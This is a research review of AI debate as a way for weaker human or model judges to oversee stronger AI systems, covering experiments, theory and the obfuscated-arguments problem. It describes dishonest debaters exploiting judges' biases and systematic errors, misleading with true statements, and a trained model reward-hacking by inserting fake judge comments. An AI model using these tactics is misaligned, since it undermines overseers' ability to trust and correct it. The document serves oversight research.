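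Hearing a second AI argue the other side didn't help the judges. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with them, and the wrong answer 17.5% of the time without them and 20.7% with them. They declined to answer the rest. These differences could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid to answer only when at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no clear effect.

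Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. But judges in both conditions saw the quotes that the writers had picked from the story, and the earlier experiment had shown that such quotes help. So the experiment tested whether arguments give any further help to a judge who already has the quotes.

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from their judges, who had to depend on the debaters. The debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but they lost a few points for each extra round. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04).

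The evidence for this difference is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the group of participants had changed somewhat. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although the same 19 people did all the judging and most of the arguing.

Judges in debates needed to see little of the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and debaters revealed 3.5% of the text, or just under 1,000 characters. Judges did worse with consultants, even though consultants revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges needed fewer quotes in debates because they could trust claims that the opponent failed to refute.

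When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. As a consultant, it was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

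The researchers also looked at why judges of human debates went wrong. There were only about 24 such cases, and many had several causes:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
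| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% |

Requiring a second round would easily keep judges from stopping too early. Inattention is more worrying, because these judges overlooked clear arguments in exchanges of about 1,000 words, even though a leaderboard ranked them by their scores. They would probably overlook more in an exchange of 100,000 words.

### Better AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of stories. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote 16 versions of their argument for each turn, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. On a separate set of questions, people who saw no arguments were right 60%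 of the time.

Letting judges ask questions during debates did not change their accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because judges could use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they found most doubtful.

In tests with model judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants lowered it. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models did the debating. This is encouraging because training would push AI systems to become more persuasive. But the debaters' range of skill was small compared with the gap between a person and a much more capable future system, and models trained to be honest may be unusually bad at defending wrong answers.

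Most of the mistakes again came from the debaters. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, and in 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. Only 9% of these debates were confusing even to an attentive reader.

### Claims people already have opinions about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, which people are more likely to have strong views about than an obscure science fiction story. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and half were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

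Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but only seven points more accurate than in their first guesses. Part of debate's lead over consultancy came from dishonest consultants misleading judges, especially those with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

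Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 507 people across five experiments. They report that among the 92 people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right answer and four switching away from it. In the consultancy group of 80 people, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

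The 92 people started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, which left them more room to improve. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. They started near 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is still a useful gain but closer to 10 points than 16.

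Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same technology. Participants scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. But when the researchers tested the 58.4% against guessing, the corrected p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence that anything carried over. They point out that 58.4% is close to the main group's 57.6%, but with samples this small, the true difference between the groups could be as large as 15 points.

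The main results look like this side by side:

| Experiment | Judges | Subject | Length of debate | What the debaters had that judges lacked | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 16 | Short stories | Four short arguments | More time with the story | 74.8% (quotes only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | Science fiction stories | About 1,000 words | The story | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
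| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Same pool | Science fiction stories | About 1,000 words | The story | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Science fiction stories | Up to 900 words | The story | 60% (no arguments), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | COVID-19 | Three rounds, about 11 minutes | Reference sources | 63.2% (before debate), 60.0% (consultancy) | 70.1% |
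| Carro and colleagues | 92 | Little-known technologies | Up to 600 words | Knowledge from training | 41.3% (before debate), 48.8% (consultancy) | 57.6% |

### Is hiding a story like posing a hard problem?

The highest accuracies in the table come from experiments in which the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. This is a convenient way to imitate the gap between an expert and a layperson, but the debaters had more information than the judge and weren't necessarily more skilled.

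A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand any sentence from it, so once the honest debater quotes the right sentence, the judge knows roughly as much as the debaters do about that point. But a judge who can't follow a proof can have the whole proof in front of them and still not know whether step 40 follows from step 39, so quoting step 40 doesn't help. The honest debater has to explain why the step follows in terms the judge can assess, and the judge has to tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good.

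The story debates seem to have worked largely by getting evidence to the judge. When Khan and colleagues gave model judges only quotes, only arguments, or both, the judges did best with only quotes, because arguments gave the dishonest debater more ways to mislead them. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. And when Parrish and colleagues gave everyone the quotes, the arguments didn't help.

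A program also checked the quotes against the story, so they were certain to be genuine. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Many technical claims depend on calculation or background knowledge, which no program can check by matching words in a text.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks with no hidden text, such as maths, coding and logic problems. The judges were weaker models that saw the same problem as the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

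People might do better than those models. In the COVID-19 and technology experiments, human judges had no single hidden text to rely on and still improved by about seven to sixteen points. But those questions were mostly about facts. One asked whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. Carro and colleagues call their task "structurally simple" because its difficulty comes from unfamiliar content rather than many steps of reasoning.

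None of the five teams tested people who could see all the evidence but lacked the skill to use it. OpenAI's earlier debates on physics questions came closer to this, and it was in those debates that OpenAI found the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### More judges, or more cautious ones

Several judges may evaluate a debate better than one. Carro and colleagues went back to their data and formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes had more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

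The improvement over a single judge is about what majority voting alone would produce. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence added only two correct verdicts across 72 groups, so it isn't clear that weighting helps.

Actual discussion didn't help in another of their experiments. People read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. But discussion did help Salerno and colleagues' mock juries when a lawyer had pointed out the flaws.

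Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in the story debates further, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, by combining the verdicts of up to six judges in a vote. They leave open whether this mainly cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Either way, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

Another option is to ignore verdicts the judge isn't sure about. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and were right about 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. This is useful when the remaining questions can go to an expert or wait, but less so if they are the long, technical ones that people most need help with.

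### When the judge is a model

Developers who use debate in training will need far more verdicts than people can give, so much of the recent work uses weaker models as judges, with mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of strong debaters and weak judges on coding and logic problems, with no information hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help further.

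Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, because it learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. When a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

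However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. This would be a serious drawback when the error depends on two steps hundreds of pages apart.

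How far the debaters outmatch the judge also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, one of them debate. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games declined as the overseen system grew stronger. In Mafia, another of the games, players try to identify a hidden enemy, and more capable models improved faster at catching the deceiver than at deceiving. That helps oversight if overseers improve along with the systems they oversee. Human judges won't improve with each new model, so they will depend more and more on the honest debater.

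### How long were these debates?

Most people could read any of the debates in the table in about five minutes. The judges could therefore check every word of the exchange, but not everything it was based on. These experiments provide little evidence about how people would judge a debate that was too long to read, or one about an argument with thousands of steps.

The hidden stories are the nearest equivalent to a long argument. They were nearly 30 times as long as the extracts that human debaters quoted from them, and judges still usually reached the right verdict. So debaters can pick out the relevant parts of a roughly 5,000-word text. But a story differs from a chain of reasoning because most of its sentences have nothing to do with the question, whereas any step in a fragile argument could be the one that matters.

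Khan and colleagues varied the length of the debate in a preliminary experiment on 32 questions. They compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, which over three rounds makes a debate of roughly 600 or 2,000 words. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92% across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so tripling the length probably made little difference.

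The judges didn't seem to mind length either. In the questionnaire, nine of the 16 said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. Seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. A longer argument about a story has room for more quotes and explanation, which makes the question easier, but a longer proof usually has more steps that could be wrong, so the same judges might find it harder.

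Michael and colleagues recognise that some questions may lead both debaters to make arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hope that judges would then say they are unsure, rather than confidently choose the wrong answer. But even in short debates about stories, their own judges were wrong in 12% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence.

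## Can a judge reach the right verdict by checking only a few steps?

People could read every word of the debates in those experiments. Computer scientists have also used mathematical proofs, instead of human judges, to study debates about arguments far too long to read. They have found that a judge can reach the right verdict on an argument of any length by checking a single well-chosen step, provided that several assumptions hold.

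### Problems that a weak judge can settle

In their original 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and assumed that both play perfectly. Debate can then answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly.

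When a single adviser presents an answer, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is a much larger class of problems than this.

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. To save the judge from testing a thousand numbers, Alice must say how many of her primes are below 512 and how many are above it, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 97 and 76, her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and she has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, perhaps 529, and Alice has committed to it being prime. The judge finds that 529 is 23 × 23, so Bob wins.

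Doubling the range adds only one round. And if Alice gives the right figures throughout, Bob never has a false one to point to.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only". They don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, and a human judge is not a program. But the results show that a judge can, in principle, supervise reasoning vastly longer than the judge could do alone.

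### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, each side makes only one move. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one of them, and the judge checks only that step.

Suppose Alice adds up a thousand receipts and writes down a running total after each one. Her final total is £10 too high, and Bob says the mistake is on line 613. The judge only has to add the amount on receipt 613 to the total on line 612 and compare the result with Alice's total on line 613. Alice wins if they match, and otherwise Bob does.

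This works because, if the final total is wrong, some line must be the first with a wrong total. On that line, Alice started from a correct total and arrived at an incorrect one, so the judge can see the mistake without checking any earlier lines. If she made no mistakes, Bob loses whichever line he points to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict. Each step in their model is a single logical operation, which turns two bits into one. With cross-examination, the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits. The logarithm is the number of bits in the line number that Bob gives, and the other three bits are the step's two inputs and the output that Alice claimed.

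An argument of 2²⁴ steps, or about 17 million, therefore requires 24 + 3 = 27 bits. An argument a thousand times longer requires only ten more bits.

The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits in any debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20" as the number a judge would read in practice for a question of that size, but it is the minimum. Cross-examining a calculation of a trillion steps would take 43, which is still tiny.

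The same method can spare the judge from reading the whole debate. After a long exchange, Alice writes out how the judge's program would evaluate it, one operation at a time, and Bob points to any operation she got wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge only needs to read a logarithmic amount for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. But the method requires the judge to be a program that both debaters know. Nobody can write out a person's reasoning this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to judges whose workings are hidden.

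### Why the judge needs an opponent

A judge with only one adviser can also sometimes reach the right verdict with a few checks. Suppose an AI system has multiplied two huge tables of numbers. Redoing the multiplication would take a long time, but a quick random test catches a wrong answer at least half the time, wherever the error is. A wrong answer passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time.

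*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses this kind of test as an example and allows for mistakes by the person running it. Because of these mistakes, each extra test adds a chance of rejecting a right answer, just as each extra step does for a judge who reads everything.

Most arguments have no such test. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that one adviser is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong, because the judge can then rely on spot checks. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-adviser method works for every argument. If the conclusion depends on every one of many human judgments being right, a judge with one adviser would have to check them all.

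In a debate, an opponent can point the judge to the step that is wrong. In theory, debate therefore has its greatest advantage over a single adviser when one wrong step is enough to make the argument fail.

### Bits are not minutes

Of the 27 bits, 24 are a line number, which a person can read in a second. Judging the step takes more effort, but it accounts for only three bits in the bound because a single logical operation is trivial to check.

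Steps in real arguments can be much harder. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The judge has to decide how relevant that experiment is to whether a different, new AI agent is scheming. Cross-examination could take the judge straight to that question, out of millions, but the judge might then need a week to answer it. Cross-examination greatly reduces the work that an argument's length creates, but it doesn't make technical steps easier to judge.

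The bound also assumes that Bob can find the error. He always can with unlimited computing power, but real AI systems have limited computing power, and the next section covers what happens when Bob fails. Even if he finds it, the judge must be able to assess that step in isolation and get it right.

Theoretical work on debate mostly assumes that the judge is accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by human judgment, so a person in these models can't be wrong.

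### Judging one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research non-profit Ought, tested how well people judge isolated steps. An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and someone else added quotations that undermined each step.

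The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. At least four judges rated each step, and Ought rejected the whole argument if any step scored too low.

The main analysis covers 49 trees, each in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. Depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotations, for an average of 4.2 steps per tree. The figures for the first two depths include two extra trees:

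| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. It chose them to keep false acceptances rare, so judges rejected more than half of the true claims even at depth 2. Three other sets of rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67% at that depth, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

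The gap between depths 1 and 2 is about two claims, and Ought says its results don't show a real difference. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text. So the experiment doesn't show whether breaking an argument into more steps helps.

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The scoring rule behind the 69% figure dealt with this by using nearly the lowest estimate any judge gave, so one sceptic's estimate could be enough to reject an argument. In a debate with a single judge, the verdict would depend heavily on who that judge was.

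Ought then looked at the mistakes under a more ordinary rule, which produced nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

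The person writing the rebuttal couldn't explain this, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought suggests letting rebuttal writers make their own claims. A real debater could do that, so some of these errors might not occur in a debate.

Other steps were hard to judge alone because the evidence was spread out. In two quotations from a review, a film's activists were called "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were in high school. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short extract showed it. In six of the twelve false rejections, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree.

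A judge who sees only one step also can't notice that two experiments share a faulty method. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate has no good way yet to combine evidence that is related in this way.

These were tiny arguments about single-page reviews, far shorter than 17 million steps. Ought's judges also assessed every step, whereas in cross-examination a judge would see only the step that Bob picked.

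### What if Bob knows the judge's weaknesses?

Bob has a lot of power because he picks the step the judge checks. Suppose the judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. If these mistakes are random lapses of attention, Bob can't predict them, and an honest Alice loses 1% of the time however long her argument is. If the same judge had to check every step, they would reject 63% of sound hundred-step arguments.

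But suppose the judge's mistakes are systematic, so that the judge would always reject certain sound steps, and Bob knows which ones. Bob can win by challenging one of those steps if Alice's argument contains any. If they make up 1% of sound steps, a hundred-step argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a thousand-step argument almost always does. A judge who checks only the step Bob challenges therefore does as badly as one who checks them all. In an argument with 17 million steps, even a judge who was wrong about only one sound step in a million would leave Bob about 17 steps to challenge.

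A dishonest Alice can use the same trick by putting her error in a step that the judge would wrongly approve. Having a panel of judges vote helps little when the other judges share this weakness.

In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, a few well-chosen checks made a judge much more accurate, though still fallible. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. When shown six random pixels of an image, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one debater claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge was then right 88.9% of the time, even though the honest debater had to be able to beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

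The lies that still succeeded mostly involved a few digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's errors were spread more evenly across digits when it saw random pixels. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke, much as Ought's rebutters could not quote missing evidence.

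### Do people have weaknesses like this?

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and checking that requires expertise. Cross-examination mainly helps with limited attention.

Psychologists have studied these biases for decades. Voudouris and colleagues mention in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that an irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer, and that a number people see early can skew their later estimates. They add that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgments of open-ended text.

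In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a six-turn debate between two AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by anchoring the reader on early information, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or lengthening the argument. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

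On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. So if judges would otherwise be right 70% of the time, a dishonest debater could cut that to about 61% with style alone. An honest debater could gain as much from the same tricks, and the experiment didn't test debates where both sides use them.

The effect of such tricks is uncertain. None of the four had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the overall test treats each verdict as independent even though the verdicts covered only four stories. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But training a debater to win would apply the same kind of selection over many more debates.

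### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a way to protect debate from errors in human judgment when nobody knows which judgments are wrong. Debate is a shortcut to the answer people would reach by making an enormous number of small judgments. If some of those judgments are systematically wrong, even a perfect debate may reproduce the resulting wrong answer.

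So Irving would let Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions, written as ε. Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever answers Bob changes. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent counts how many of 99 papers support an assumption. If Bob may change nine of the 99 judgments, an agent with 66 supporting papers still has a majority of 57. An agent with 50 loses even if it is right about all 50, because Bob can reduce its count to 41.

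This protects the judge from false acceptances, but it also means rejecting every fragile argument that depends on human judgment. The remaining arguments are largely those that Chen and colleagues can handle with a single adviser. Debate's theoretical advantage on fragile arguments therefore depends on the judge making no predictable errors.

It is also unclear which questions the fraction should refer to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but if most of that 1% are about obscure statistics, trained debaters could steer every debate towards that topic. Developers could avoid this problem by using the error rate on the questions that debaters actually raise. They could see those questions, but they would still have to assume or find out how often people answer them correctly.

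In a comment on the post, Wei Dai points out the opposite problem, that Alice could lose even when she is right. The judgments relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible judgments, so Bob might be able to overrule every relevant one. Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers.

Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits this "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by how large ε can be while still allowing useful work, instead of by how often people are wrong.

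### True statements that mislead

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a wrong impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater could prove this with many facts but chooses the ones that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge rules correctly but may also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody argued about maintenance.

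Holland and colleagues study this in a version of cross-examination where Alice states a probability at each step. Both sides have to estimate these probabilities from samples, so Bob objects only if Alice's figure is off by more than some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, and Alice raises every figure by one point to hint at something unrelated to the question. Bob has no grounds to object to any step, and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. But the hint gets clearer with every step, so the transcript of a longer debate can reveal more about the unrelated matter even when the verdict is right.

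The proof is about how much information the transcript contains. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the hint or believe anything false because of it.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out, so over 100 steps an average error of half a point would be as easy to detect as a five-point error in one step. But the judge must then check all 100 steps to settle the challenge.

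A judge who read only 27 bits would see very little of such a hint. People who later read the full winning argument would be more exposed to it, and anyone responsible for repairing the bridge would probably want to read that argument.

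## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

Cross-examination lets a judge settle an argument of 17 million steps by checking just one, but only if Bob knows which step to challenge, and he may not. People often know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument for it fails, as with a clever proof that 1 = 2.

Two debaters can both know that a long argument reaches a wrong conclusion, yet neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this problem obfuscated arguments. In 2020, after a long series of debates between people, they reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often exploit it.

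### Debates about physics

The debates were about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track, a ball on a string and the like. The first judges the researchers hired online were often careless, so the researchers added a screening test. To qualify, a judge had to get five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Judges who passed could reason well but probably couldn't solve the debated problems on their own. Overseeing an advanced AI system is more like judging these debates than judging the short-story debates, where the judges lacked only the text.

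Nobody found a remedy for obfuscated arguments, although the researchers had already found remedies for several other dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. One remedy was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point, so that inconsistent answers would reveal the tactic.

Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims that together implied it, then supported each of those claims the same way, which produced a tree. In an obfuscated tree, nearly every claim was true, but a few errors made the whole argument fail. At the early branches, the honest debater couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. Finding it seemed to require looking at every claim.

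Honest arguments had a similar shape. Barnes and Christiano show partly finished honest trees that already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. Another had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches. Their largest disagreement was over a claim that one side thought was about 100% likely to be true and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

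The difference between 100% and 96% confidence in each claim matters when an argument is long. If 30 claims each have an independent 4% chance of being wrong, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them is. A debater can therefore accept every claim as very likely true and still say that the conclusion is probably false.

### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

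The honest debater runs a standard test that can show a number has factors without finding them, and tries to convince the judge that the test works by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right about such numbers. The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no factors because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X.

At least one of the dishonest debater's two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably pick the false half, then the false half of that half, and so on, would end up with a factor. So the honest debater can only say that at least one of the two claims is wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the test.

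A judge could probably avoid being fooled by this example. Checking a proof about a test is much easier than searching for the factors of a huge number, so the honest debater can argue that someone would have found a mistake in the proof if there were one. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty.

Obfuscated arguments are hard to recognise because honest arguments can also be long and fragile, and can also fail to reflect how the debater actually reached the answer. An expert may solve a problem quickly using concepts and instincts from years of practice. To convince someone without that experience, the expert has to build a much longer argument, and may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

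When neither debater can find the flaw, the judge learns very little from checking one claim at random, because a flawed argument will usually pass too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small or robust enough that a random search would find its flaws. This was a big retreat from the original hope that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write down.

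There is little evidence about how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, but they don't report how often such arguments fooled judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Still, these argument trees had only a few dozen claims, so an argument doesn't have to be enormous for both debaters to miss its flaw.

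### Writing out the whole argument

Theorists have responded by changing the rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob predicts how a person would judge each step. If there is a mistake, he will find it, and the human judge only has to check the step he challenges.

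The debate is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. When human judgments are predictable, the judge doesn't need to make more of them for a longer argument. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The paper also covers judgments on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people judges it, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

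How precisely the judge must estimate the disputed probability depends on how fragile the argument is. In a chain of *n* steps that must all hold, a small error in the probability of every step can produce an error about *n* times as large in the probability of the conclusion. The judge's estimate must then be *n* times as precise, which takes about *n*² times as many human judgments, or a million times as many for a chain of 1,000 steps. Even for the most robust arguments, the protocol as written requires millions of judgments of the disputed step, though researchers rarely try to minimize the numbers in proofs like this.

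The main limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps using shortcuts it learned in training, but a version that people can check might be far too long to produce.

A follow-up post from 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why the obfuscated arguments problem is hard to avoid. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to an AI, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. It would be much less work for Alice to write the 1,000 short steps, let Bob pick one, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But Bob then has to know which short step is wrong before he sees its explanation. If he doesn't, he has to check the full million steps.

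The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she says. If she claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factors in some range, Bob could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice a similar question about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can check her answer.

This idea doesn't work in general. For some problems, nobody can create a realistic example along with its answer. Alice might also notice that Bob's question was a test and say she didn't know. The post leaves open how to show that two problems are similar enough for the test to be fair.

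### Letting Bob be unsure

Another approach doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and breaks that subclaim down in the same way. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

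Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors and loses points when she gets it wrong. These errors include cases where his probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those he gave in the previous round. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies for several rounds, he loses more when Alice exposes him than he gained by lying.

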